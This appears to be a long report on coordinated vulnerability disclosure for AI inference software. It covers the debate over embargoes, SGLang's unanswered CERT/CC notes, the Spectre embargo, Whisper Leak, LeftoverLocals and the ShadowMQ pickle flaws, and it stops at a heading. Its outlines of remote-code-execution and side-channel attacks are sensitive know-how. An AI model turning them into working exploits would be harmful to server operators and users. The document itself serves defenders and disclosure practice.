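Maintainers can ignore an ordinary bug report, but they have traditionally treated vulnerability reports as an exception. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that the reasons for this no longer hold. Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for Google's Go programming language, used to teach new members that finders were doing them a favour by sharing a rare insight and keeping it private until users had a fix. In return, maintainers owed the finder a prompt reply and public credit.

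In Valsorda's view, language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and both maintainers and attackers can run them. The insight a report offers is therefore no longer rare, and keeping it private achieves less. Maintainers lack time to work out which suspected flaws are real, and a stranger's report doesn't save them that time, because they have to check it just as they would check a model's output. Valsorda had recently thought that curl's July pause went too far, but could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

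There is some evidence that separate groups find the same flaws, but it doesn't show how often. The security company Calif found one of the PHP flaws with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both. Lang, an engineer at Red Hat, has seen several independent groups use AI to find the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

A recent flaw in curl is evidence against Valsorda's argument. By September 2026, the project had made 200 to 300 fixes over months of work on problems found by AI tools, including Anthropic's Mythos model. A researcher at Anthropic then used a new scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which the earlier scans had apparently missed. The report included a complete demonstration, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Private reports can therefore still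 contain insights that a project could not easily have obtained itself, and Valsorda's argument is most convincing for flaws that an ordinary scan would find.

A separate objection to secrecy is that it makes flaws harder to fix. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, writes that maintainers working under embargo can't use the public code repository, run their usual automated tests or ask the community to review the fix, and they have to remember who knows about which flaw. Bressers welcomes curl's change of policy but admits that the expected benefits are speculation. Eight of the 80 maintainers surveyed by Ayala and colleagues also complained that GitHub's automated tests don't work in private copies of a project.

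Some maintainers have already given up on embargoes. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found. In the same discussion, Willy Tarreau, who leads the HAProxy networking project, argued that users remain exposed for as long as maintainers wait (quoted in Allard, 2026). Tarreau now releases fixes quickly and leaves unnecessary details out of the public description. But Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this hides security fixes from people who build on the software (quoted in Greg KH, 2026). Developers of a desktop tool that bundles an engine might skip an update because nothing in it looks urgent.

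Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, defends coordinated disclosure in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026). The post argues that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, even though AI can find and exploit flaws quickly. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), apparently a Spanish version of the post, explains that experts still have to confirm a finding, judge its real impact, develop a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. To do this together, they need to trust one another, which faster machines can't make them do.

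Red Hat also argues that if a finder publishes a severe flaw without a patch, attackers can exploit it while users are defenceless. The company has a commercial interest in early notice, which lets it have a tested fix ready for its customers on the day of publication, but those customers also benefit.

Valsorda and Red Hat are partly talking about different things. Valsorda is right that reports take less effort to produce than they did and no longer automatically deserve a maintainer's time. But that doesn't help a host test a fix and install it on hundreds of servers any faster. Curl divides flaws by severity, which takes account of both points and would suit inference engines well. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a server should stay private while there is a realistic chance of a prompt fix. Maintainers may as well fix a flaw in public if it only crashes a local program under an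 unlikely combination of settings.

### SGLang's missing replies

Between April and July 2026, CERT/CC published four notes about vulnerabilities in the SGLang engine. In each one, it reported that coordination with the maintainers had failed.

The first appeared on 20 April. A malicious model file could run commands on an SGLang server. CERT/CC had received neither a reply nor a patch, so it recommended replacing the component that runs chat templates with a restricted version.

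CERT/CC published the second note, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), on 18 May. It had notified the project of the three flaws on 2 April, so it waited 46 days, almost exactly its usual period. It advised users to keep the affected services off untrusted networks. It also distinguished one of the flaws from two earlier ones with their own CVE identifiers, so the project's security problems that year began before April.

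In the third note, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on 16 July, CERT/CC again recorded no reply and no patch. But it acknowledged that the maintainers had started to replace pickle, the storage format behind several of the flaws, with a safer one. The unsafe option was still on by default, so CERT/CC told users how to turn it off.

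Two weeks later, on 30 July, CERT/CC described six more unpatched flaws and said its attempts at coordination had failed. The replacement of pickle was still unfinished.

| Note | Flaws | What an attacker could do | What users could do without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 1 | Run commands through a malicious model file | Change one component in the code |
| 18 May | 3 | Run commands or write files over the network | Restrict network access |
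| 16 July | 1 | Run commands over the network | Restrict access and turn off the pickle option |
| 30 July | 6 | Run commands, obtain access keys or copy a model's weights, depending on the flaw | The same, and disable unused features |

Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the silence. SGLang's maintainers include people from Meta, NVIDIA and AMD, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, and from RadixArk, a company built around the engine. RadixArk launched on 5 May with $100 million of investment, according to Doolpa's *RadixArk Raises $100M Seed to Grow SGLang Inference Engine*.

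The project was active. On 25 April, five days after the first note, LMSYS (2026), which publishes SGLang's announcements, reported that the engine supported DeepSeek-V4 on its launch day. On 15 July, the day before the third note, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) announced launch-day support for another model.

The maintainers' silence may have an innocent explanation. The people who add new models may not be the ones who read security reports, and CERT/CC's messages may have gone to an address that nobody checks. The maintainers may also have preferred to replace pickle throughout the engine before discussing individual flaws. CERT/CC had received no statement from them when it wrote its notes, so the official record contains only CERT/CC's account. But if they were working on a fix, even a two-line reply would have helped CERT/CC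 give users better advice.

The last note links to six advisory pages in SGLang's own GitHub repository, which suggests that the finder had also submitted the same reports through GitHub's private form. By then, the maintainers had begun to deal with pickle in public code, so a finder who gets no answer should check a project's recent changes before deciding that nothing is happening.

### From the first message to escalation

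The most useful thing a finder can do to get an answer is to confirm that the flaw is real before sending the first message. When a Mythos scan of curl reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, the security team spent several hours on them and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. A finder could have ruled out three of the others by reading curl's documentation, which already described the behaviour.

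Liu and colleagues found that maintainers were more likely to confirm a problem when the finder had used AI to reproduce it, but using AI to write the report made no clear difference. Maintainers rejected 24 per cent of demonstrations that AI had visibly written (8 of 34), compared with 5 per cent of the rest. That sample is small, but running a demonstration once on the current version takes the finder very little effort.

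The researchers followed their own advice when they reported 53 bugs that they had found with AI. They reduced each demonstration to the smallest input that worked, ran it on the latest version and had a colleague look for mistakes. Maintainers had confirmed 37 of the bugs, rejected two and not yet decided on the rest. All the bugs came from fuzzing, which feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and such bugs are relatively easy to demonstrate. Maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the reports they decided, compared with 73 per cent of the decided fuzzing reports in the main study. The extra care may have helped, but by less than the 95 per cent rate suggests.

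With several flaws to report, the finder should ask how the project wants to receive them. Stenberg suggests offering separate reports, a single list or a slow, steady pace. One maintainer told Ayala and colleagues about a company that sends a batch of bugs about twice a year and allows time to fix them. The maintainer was grateful. A first message might read like this:

> I found 12 possible vulnerabilities in version 2.4 and reproduced five of them. One lets an unauthenticated user run commands on the server, so I'm sending that one today with a patch. How would you like to receive the other four? I won't send the seven I haven't reproduced unless you want them.

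The report should open with a few sentences, written by a person, on what the flaw is and what harm it can do. Stenberg thinks a finder who can't write them doesn't yet understand the flaw. The finder should also separate what happened in the test from any theory about the cause. Liu and colleagues found that even in reports of real bugs, maintainers rejected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes.

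A patch is still worth attaching. Stenberg finds one useful even if it gets only 80 per cent of the way, because it helps the team understand the problem. For an inference engine, the finder should check that the attack no longer works after the patch, run the project's existing tests and confirm that a few ordinary models still load and answer normally. These results are especially helpful to maintainers who can't use their automated tests under embargo. The finder should also list anything left untested, such as a type of graphics card they don't own.

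If there is no reply after a week, a short reminder is reasonable. Ollama answered Cyera's report only after a reminder. The finder should also check whether the project has announced a break. For example, curl did not reopen for reports until 3 August, so a 30-day deadline that began on 1 July would have expired during its break. Unless attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline should be counted from the day the project starts accepting reports again.

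The second contact should be a person or team with a different inbox, such as a maintainer who recently changed the affected code or a company that employs several maintainers. For SGLang, a finder could have asked the security teams at NVIDIA or AMD to pass a message to their colleagues. The finder should ask who handles security and send the details only after getting an answer.

After about two weeks of silence, the finder should involve a coordinator such as CERT/CC and send it the original report, the dates of each attempt to reach the maintainers, and any patch. A coordinator can't make anyone reply, as the SGLang case shows, so it is worth asking it to approach the main hosts and desktop tool developers at the same time, since they can protect their users without the engine's maintainers.

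A refusal differs from silence because the maintainer has made a decision. In one case, the curl project fixed a bug but decided it was too unlikely to cause harm to deserve a CVE identifier. The finder took the dispute to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026. Stenberg gave much the same answer each time, and MITRE eventually agreed with the project. A finder who disagrees about severity should present new evidence, such as a realistic set-up in which the attack works, and otherwise accept the decision.

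### Publishing without a patch

If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder has to decide what to publish. The case for publishing is strongest when users can protect themselves. In all four SGLang notes, CERT/CC gave operators steps they could take without the maintainers, such as moving the server off the public internet or turning off a risky feature. Operators who didn't know about the flaws would have had no particular reason to do either. Publication can also pressure a vendor, as the earlier research on patch times found. And withholding the details protects nobody if other people have already found the same flaw.

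On the other hand, attackers can use a public warning to find flaws, and the SGLang notes name the vulnerable features. Many people who run inference servers don't install existing patches, so they are unlikely to follow a workaround published on a coordinator's website. Publication also didn't get CERT/CC a reply from the maintainers. It was still recording failed attempts to reach them more than three months after its first note, although the notes may have encouraged them to replace pickle.

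Neither side of this argument has a count of attacks that followed such warnings, so the finder has to judge each case. The finder should mainly consider how many users can apply a workaround. If most can, the finder should publish a warning on the deadline that lists the affected versions, the settings that make a server vulnerable, the workaround and a way to check that it works. The warning should not include a working attack, because users don't need one to protect themselves.

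Publishing a patch that the finder has tested but the maintainers haven't reviewed gives skilled operators a repair, but it also shows attackers exactly what was wrong. The patch may also break something the finder didn't test. It is safer to offer it privately to the main hosts first. If the maintainers still haven't responded, the finder can publish it later, clearly marked as unofficial.

Early publication does more harm if the only workaround is to switch the engine off. In that case, the finder should ask the coordinator to warn the largest hosts and keep trying to reach the maintainers. The finder should publish only that the engine has a serious unpatched flaw, so that companies can decide whether to move sensitive work elsewhere. This may still lead some attackers to the flaw, but keeping quiet indefinitely would leave users dependent on maintainers who may never answer. If attacks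 begin, the finder should release whatever details defenders need to detect them.

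## What the Spectre embargo and later multi-vendor cases showed

A finder who reaches one willing maintainer can agree on a publication date with that person. In multi-party disclosure, several organisations have to fix or respond to the same flaw, and one may need a week while another needs six months. The first to publish a fix may reveal the flaw to attackers while the others' users are still unprotected. The organisations therefore usually agree to an embargo, under which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private until a set date.

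The best-documented embargo covered Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that became public in January 2018. Much of what happened is on record because the US Congress later asked the companies involved to explain whom they had told and why.

### A flaw no company could fix alone

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A malicious program can detect those traces by timing memory responses, and use them to work out data it isn't allowed to read, such as another program's passwords. Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, described three variants of this attack, which between them affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. Two became known as Spectre and the third as Meltdown.

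Intel could update its processors' microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, but operating system makers had to supply many of the protections. Computer makers and cloud companies then had to test and install them. Arm sells designs to chip manufacturers and has no direct contact with most of the people who use them. Together, these companies could only reduce the problem. CERT/CC's Art Manion told senators in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that fully resolving most of the flaws would require new hardware.

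### Who knew, and when

The timeline below combines Horn's account with three others: *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018), by Arm's chief marketing officer; *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (2019), by the Linux maintainer Thomas Gleixner; and *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018), which describes a developers' panel. Gleixner dates the first reports to July 2017, but Horn and Kim both give 1 June.

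| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Project Zero tells Intel, AMD and Arm |
| By 11 June | Arm tells the partners that design their own processors |
| August | Microsoft, Apple and others learn of the flaws |
| September | Red Hat, SUSE and other vendors learn of them but may not talk to one another |
| October | Some Linux kernel maintainers learn part of the Meltdown problem |
| November | An outside researcher notices a new protection in a test version of Windows |
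| 21 December | Intel tells the kernel maintainers about Spectre |
| Around Christmas | Developers of FreeBSD, a smaller operating system, find out |
| 3 January 2018 | The flaws become public |
| 9 January 2018 | Planned publication date |

Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August. Intel (2018) told a House committee that Project Zero extended it to 9 January after consulting the companies developing protections. According to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*, none of the seven companies that answered the committee's questions had told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the federal government's emergency response team, about the flaws before 3 January.

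Intel said it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help build or install protections. It planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It had no sign that attackers were using the flaws, and it argued that telling more people would have made a leak more likely without producing fixes faster.

Basing early disclosure on who can help with a fix proved awkward, because Intel's early list included Chinese companies but not the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). CyberScoop reported that at the Senate hearing in July 2018, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said Huawei had also known before the public did. Thune conceded that this was "perhaps necessary" but worried about the company's ties to the Chinese government. Intel declined to testify at the hearing.

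### Problems caused by the small circle

The companies that sell versions of Linux normally work on security fixes together. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, told eWeek that for Spectre, Intel put SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical in separate teams and never told Oracle. Lutomirski (2018) wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that kernel developers "weren't allowed to have a sane process".

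The results were worst for Spectre, which the kernel maintainers learned about 13 days before it became public. Gleixner recalls three competing sets of patches, all broken, and a discussion that made no progress because the developers lacked information. Without the leak, disclosure would have come on the planned date and they would have had 19 days, which would hardly have been enough either. Most of the damage therefore came from telling the maintainers late, and the leak made it only a little worse.

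Smaller cloud companies had no warning. Katie McLaughlin, who worked at the website host Divio, told the panel that the news took the company by surprise. Divio protected its customers by switching their sites to read-only mode, and three weeks later its operating system still lacked some of the fixes. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired the panel, pointed out that giving early notice to only the largest clouds also gives them a commercial advantage.

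CERT/CC and other public bodies had to learn about the flaws at the same time as the people seeking their advice. Manion said that many organisations spent a lot of effort trying to understand the problem, which diverted attention from security issues that may have been more urgent.

Secrecy doesn't explain every bad patch, though. Microsoft had known since about August, yet its first Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user read the kernel's memory and take full control of the computer. Intel had known since June, and its microcode updates made some machines unstable. Manion blames the complexity of the flaws as well as the lack of time.

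### How the secret got out

Linux developers discuss and publish their changes openly, so they had to work on the Meltdown fix in public. Their cover story was plausible because the fix, which separates the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs, also strengthens an older defence that hides the kernel's location in memory. But the fix slowed computers down, and Linus Torvalds accepted it even though he usually blocks changes that do this.

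Outsiders noticed the change, and one thought it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure", according to a passage quoted by Willison. A tweet then drew wider attention, CyberScoop reported, and the companies published six days early. Project Zero and its partners had limited how many people knew, but the fix revealed the secret. Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, describes this as a general weakness of embargoes, since both researchers and attackers study patches for signs of flaws that vendors have quietly fixed.

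Disclosure six days early mattered most to people who were due to be told at the last moment. Intel never gave governments its advance briefings. Microsoft has a programme that warns some governments five days before publication, but that warning would have gone out on 4 January, the day after the flaws became public.

It isn't obvious that a larger circle would have leaked sooner. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* accepts that a leak becomes likelier as more parties join and the embargo lasts longer. But not everyone has to know from the start. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organisation has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the secret in any month. If 20 organisations keep it for seven months, the chance of a leak is

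1 − 0.995^(20 × 7) ≈ 50%

Telling ten more organisations at the beginning would raise this to 65 per cent. Waiting until the last month to tell them would raise it to 53 per cent, a small increase that is worth accepting if those ten can prepare millions of users.

Manion recommended notifying organisations in stages like these, starting with the companies whose products contain the flaw, then those who build on their products, and finally, in rare cases, major service providers and the bodies that protect critical infrastructure. A vendor that insists on publishing quickly could be told shortly before the public date. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases.

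### What the secrecy achieved

The companies kept the secret for seven months even though many of them compete with one another. Kees Cook, a Google engineer on the panel, thought the embargo had worked fairly well and the real failure was in who was notified. If the news had broken in July 2017, users would have waited months for any fix. By the time it did, large companies had protections ready for many of their users. Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but said the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak.

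A later review on the website of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, found that attackers had not yet used Spectre widely. The embargo may be only part of the reason, because Spectre is also hard to exploit and the details differ from one system to another.

Nobody knows whether the embargo kept the flaws secret from the most capable attackers. Several groups of researchers had found them independently, so others could have too. Corbet had heard rumours that someone was offering them for sale before January. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, suspected that governments had been watching the channels the companies used and had learned of the flaws when the companies did. Neither offered proof. If Huang is right, limiting disclosure to a small group delays the people developing fixes but does little to delay those attackers.

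### How Linux changed its procedure

The next serious Intel flaw, L1TF, was handled better before it became public in August 2018. In a message also titled *Handling of embargoed security issues* (2018), Gleixner attributes the improvement to Intel telling the kernel developers reasonably early and letting everyone involved talk to one another. Arm also changed its practice. For a fourth variant of Spectre, it told affected chip makers about a month before publication and briefed the US government in advance.

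The kernel developers then turned these improvements into a written procedure. For flaws in Linux itself, they normally allow an embargo of only seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Hardware flaws take longer because the fixes may depend on microcode and on other operating systems. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* sets out the following steps.

1. The company or researcher reports the flaw to a small hardware security team, with a list of everyone else who knows or should know.
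2. The team sets up an encrypted mailing list for that one flaw and proposes kernel developers with the right expertise.
3. Those developers promise to keep the secret and begin work on a fix, in a private copy of the code.
4. They can bring in other experts at any time. If an expert's employer isn't already on the list, whoever reported the flaw has five working days to object, and silence counts as consent.
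5. Everyone agrees on a date, and the developers publish the fix to the whole world at once.

The promise replaces the non-disclosure agreements that company lawyers prefer, which the kernel community can't sign because it isn't a legal body. A developer who breaks the promise loses access to current and future cases. Gleixner considers this a strong deterrent, since these developers depend on their colleagues' trust.

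The list of contacts is probably the most valuable part, because it keeps groups from being isolated from one another as they were in 2017. The five-day limit also stops a company from keeping an expert out by not answering. According to the documentation, an embargo should be as short as possible while still letting everyone prepare, and should not be extended to suit a conference talk.

The procedure has its own drawbacks. As in other embargoes, testing suffers because developers may not use their employers' shared systems. The procedure also does little for a small cloud company like Divio, which won't know about a flaw in advance, while a large one whose engineers are helping with the fix will. Linux doesn't warn organisations about these flaws before disclosure, whereas vLLM may warn selected ones a few days early.

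### FIRST's guidelines

The companies that handled Spectre already had some guidance. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published its first guidelines for multi-party cases in June 2017, the month in which the three chip designers received Project Zero's report. The current version is FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). It gives six general practices:

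- Set up procedures and contacts before anything goes wrong.
- Communicate clearly and consistently.
- Build trust, for example by protecting reports and testing fixes.
- Keep users' exposure to the flaw as short as possible.
- Respond quickly if the flaw becomes public early.
- Use a coordinator when the case needs one.

A finder who reports a flaw to only one vendor can leave other vendors' products vulnerable for years. This happened with httpoxy, a flaw that affected many web servers and programming tools. Someone first found it in 2001 and others rediscovered it several times, but nobody checked how many other products had it. When an exploit turned up in use in 2016, a wider search led to 14 CVE identifiers.

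OpenSSL is a library that encrypts internet traffic. Its developers fixed a bug in June 2015 and realised only in May 2016 that it had been a vulnerability. Vendors who had adopted the whole new version were protected from it 11 months before those who copied across only the fixes with CVE identifiers. Developers who bundle an inference engine in a desktop tool face the same choice whenever the engine has a new release.

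FIRST also suggests early public notices, similar to Project Zero's. In 2016 OpenSSL's developers gave five days' notice of a serious fix so companies could have staff ready. Such a notice might have helped the smaller cloud providers in January 2018, but announcing that every operating system needed an urgent update would have led many people to look for the reason.

FIRST's guidelines are voluntary. A group that shares reports can expel a member for leaking, but FIRST can't make a vendor tell its competitors about a flaw or answer a coordinator's email.

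### Trojan Source and Whisper Leak

Spectre was unusual because one company's fix often depended on another's. In other cases, each vendor can fix its own product independently, and the main difficulty is getting them all to act.

Trojan Source, which became public in 2021, was a flaw of this sort. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson found that invisible text-direction characters could make a program's source code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer ran something different. The flaw affected compilers, code editors and code-hosting sites, each of which could add its own warning. Boucher and Anderson then studied the disclosure itself in *Talking Trojan* (2022). They compared the responses of companies with those of non-profits, and companies that handled reports themselves with those that outsourced the work. They also compared the case with a similar trick against machine-learning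 systems that process language.

A more recent case involved hosted AI models. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how someone who can watch encrypted traffic between a user and a language model may be able to guess the conversation's topic from the size and timing of the data. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to make changes, and several never replied despite repeated reminders.

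The researchers name only four providers that had fixed the problem after five months, although Microsoft's security response centre helped contact the rest. Waiting longer might have added one or two more to that list, but it would also have left customers of the silent providers unaware that they were exposed, so publishing in November was reasonable.

### LeftoverLocals

LeftoverLocals is more relevant to open-weight models because the researchers demonstrated it on llama.cpp. It affects graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic for a language model. A GPU has small areas of fast local memory. Some chips don't clear this memory between programs, so a program can read what the previous one left behind.

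Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, tested this on an AMD graphics card running a model with 7 billion parameters. Each operation leaked about 5.5 megabytes, adding up to 181 megabytes per question. An attacker with another account on the same machine could use this data to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy. The attack works only on a model whose weights the attacker can also obtain. The attacker first identifies the model from fragments in memory, then steals the data entering its last layer and repeats the final calculation with a downloaded copy of the weights.

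Trail of Bits, where both researchers worked, asked CERT/CC to help coordinate with seven GPU makers. The table shows the situation on 1 February 2024, about two weeks after publication.

| Company | Affected? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Newest chips fixed; a MacBook with the M2 chip still vulnerable |
| AMD | Yes | Still considering how to protect its devices |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware fix for some devices |
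| Imagination | Some chips | Fix supplied to customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No | Confirmed that it was unaffected |
| Arm | No | Confirmed that it was unaffected |
| Intel | Not in tests of two chips | No reply |

Unlike Spectre, this case had a neutral coordinator from early on, and every major GPU maker had a chance to respond. Apple still did not reply until 13 January, three days before publication, after several attempts to reach it through CERT/CC.

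The developers of an engine could work around the flaw by making their GPU code overwrite the local memory before it finishes, but this was not easy. They would have to add this step to every GPU routine that uses local memory, and stop the compiler, which turns their code into instructions for the chip, from removing the step because it looks pointless. An ordinary user of llama.cpp could not make these changes.

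Sorensen and Khlaaf also published a working demonstration while AMD had no fix. That would normally be a bad idea, but code to steal the data can be shorter than ten lines, so a clear description of the flaw would already have told competent attackers most of what they needed.

### Skill or luck

A disclosure can go well because people handled it well or because no attacker happened to be looking. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, propose a way to tell these apart. Their model also forms part of Vultron, a protocol for multi-party disclosure that Allen Householder developed at CERT/CC. It reduces every case to six events:

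- V: the vendor learns of the flaw
- F: a fix is ready
- D: users have installed the fix
- P: the public learns of the flaw
- X: a working exploit becomes public
- A: attacks begin

A string of six letters gives the current state, with a capital for each event that has happened. In the state Vfdpxa, for example, the vendor knows about the flaw and nothing else has happened. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* defines a history as an ordering of all six events. A vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist, so V comes before F and F before D. Under the model's assumptions, a public exploit also makes the flaw public immediately, and the vendor then learns of it at once. These constraints leave 70 possible histories.

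CERT/CC's model of vulnerability disclosure has 12 preferences, each about which of two events should come first. *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* treats a case as bad if attacks come before the vendor knows of the flaw. In the best order, the vendor learns of the flaw (V), a fix is ready (F), the fix is deployed (D), the public learns of the flaw (P), an exploit is published (X), and attacks occur (A), so users are safe before anyone besides the vendor hears of the flaw.

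Some of these preferences are easy to satisfy by accident. If every possible next event is equally likely, V comes before A in three-quarters of cases, because at the start only one of the four possible events (V, P, X and A) is an attack, and P and X both lead straight to V. It is much harder to get D before P. Each of the three steps V, F and D has to happen before either public news or a public exploit, with a chance of one in three each time:

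1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 ≈ 0.037

A measure of skill then compares the observed frequency with this baseline, f:

skill = (observed − f) / (1 − f)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than luck. If vendors know about a flaw before attacks begin in 90 per cent of cases, when luck alone would give 75 per cent, they score (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.6. To get the same score for installing fixes before publication, they need to succeed in only 61 per cent of cases. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the model to a varied set of real vulnerabilities and found less skill overall than in data from a single vendor.

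Where Spectre fits in the model depends on whose users are counted, because fixes reached some systems before 3 January and others weeks later. The rough scores in the following table are based on the assumption that exploit code appeared between the announcement and the later fixes, and that any attacks came last. Kim testified that researchers had seen a rise in malicious code only after publication.

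| System | Order of events | Preferences met |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud that installed protections early | V, F, D, P, X, A | 12 of 12 |
| Small cloud still waiting for its operating system's fixes | V, P, X, F, D, A | 8 of 12 |

The small cloud provider fails four of the model's preferences because neither the fix nor its installation came before the announcement or the exploit code. The model can't show whether a different embargo would have helped, and one case is too few to separate skill from luck. The model also counts a broken patch as a fix, which makes the Spectre response look better than it was.

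Vultron deals with the first difficulty by recording V, F and D separately for each participant, while P, X and A apply to everyone. If one vendor publishes early, it therefore changes the case's state for every participant, including vendors that have no fix. Vultron also tracks whether an embargo has been proposed, accepted or ended. Participants should end the embargo once the flaw is public or attacks have begun.

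The model fits a vulnerability in an inference engine well, but it fits a jailbreak of an open-weight model less well. Some people will always run the old weights, so D will never happen for every user. A coordinator could still use the model by counting D separately for each host, from the day that host installs a filter.

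## Coordinating a flaw shared by several inference engines

The companies that handled Spectre had to work together because they sold or supported the same processors. Inference engines can share a flaw simply because their developers copy code from one another. Each project then has to repair its own copy on its own schedule.

### How ShadowMQ spread

Llama Stack is Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Its processes exchanged messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The library's Python version, pyzmq, has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and loads it with pickle, the format that can run code when a program loads it. Llama Stack used this function on a network connection without checking who was sending, so anyone who could reach the connection could run commands on the server.

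Oligo Security, which sells software that detects such attacks, reports in *CVE-2024-50050* that it told Meta about the flaw on 29 September 2024. Meta released a fix 11 days later and issued a CVE identifier on 24 October. The maintainer of pyzmq agreed that the function was unsafe with untrusted data, but pointed out that Meta had chosen to use it on an open connection. Pyzmq added a clear warning to its documentation and changed its examples so that programs sign their messages.

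The warning could help people writing new code, but several engines already contained the same mistake. Oligo Security found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research engine from Microsoft. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025.

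| Engine | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Left the old component unfixed; the newer default one was safe | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Made the engine check each message against a secret key | May 2025 |
| Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |
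| Sarathi-Serve | No fix | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

Oligo lists vLLM as fixed, but vLLM (2025) announced on 6 May that it had decided not to fix the flaw. A fix would have required invasive changes to V0, an old component that had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The flaw also affected only people who spread one model across several machines, and vLLM advised them to use a secure network. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) gives the same explanation. vLLM's advisory lists 0.10.0 as the patched version, so a company that had kept V0 switched on in an earlier release could have wrongly concluded from Oligo's timeline that it was safe.

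### What the delay meant for users

vLLM published its advisory 208 days after Meta's fix. Until then, anyone could read Meta's change, search other engines for the same function and find vLLM's copy. Oligo wrote in its article about the Meta flaw that several other frameworks misused pyzmq, but didn't name them. A company running vLLM across several machines had no notice during this period that it should check its network.

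The number of servers at risk is unclear. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but a lot of other software uses ZeroMQ, and only some of these connections clearly belonged to inference servers. There is also no sign that attackers took advantage of the delay. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation in the assessment it added to vLLM's CVE record on 6 May 2025, but that was the day the flaw became public.

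SGLang's users waited much longer. On 5 November 2025, the project added a module for image and video models that contained the same unsafe pattern, according to Orca Security. SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis of their older code by the time Oligo published it that month. Orca counted more than 20 places where SGLang loaded data with pickle, and different teams maintained the affected parts.

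Orca reported the new flaws to SGLang and CERT/CC on 4 February 2026, and CERT/CC set 26 March as the publication date. But on 10 March, 34 days after Orca's report, a second group told SGLang that it had independently found one of the same flaws, as described in Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*. Orca published the next day, 15 days early, without giving a reason in its timeline. One case can't establish how often flaws are rediscovered.

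A volunteer then publicly proposed that SGLang use a restricted loader that accepts only approved types of data (zwang86, 2026, *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*). One maintainer asked how much this would slow the engine down, and the answer was less than a millionth of a second per message. The same maintainer thought the CVE records exaggerated the danger, because companies usually run inference servers on private networks. Another maintainer showed that attackers could get around the loader however carefully the project wrote its list of approved types.

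They agreed to use the filter only in a debugging script and to replace pickle in the network code later. SGLang accepted this smaller change on 27 March. CERT/CC's coordinator had been unable to reach the maintainers and asked for a contact in the same public discussion.

CERT/CC updated its note on 7 April to say that SGLang 0.5.10 addressed all three flaws in Orca's report. The note links to the March change, which fixed only the script, so an operator would have to check whether the release also fixed the network code. On 30 July, nearly 22 months after Meta's fix, CERT/CC described a flaw elsewhere in SGLang that let attackers bypass the same filter, much as the maintainer had predicted.

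In September 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) reported a critical flaw in how another engine, LightLLM, loads untrusted data. The flaw is of the same broad type as the one these engines share, but that doesn't show that LightLLM copied anyone's code.

### The same mistake in chat templates

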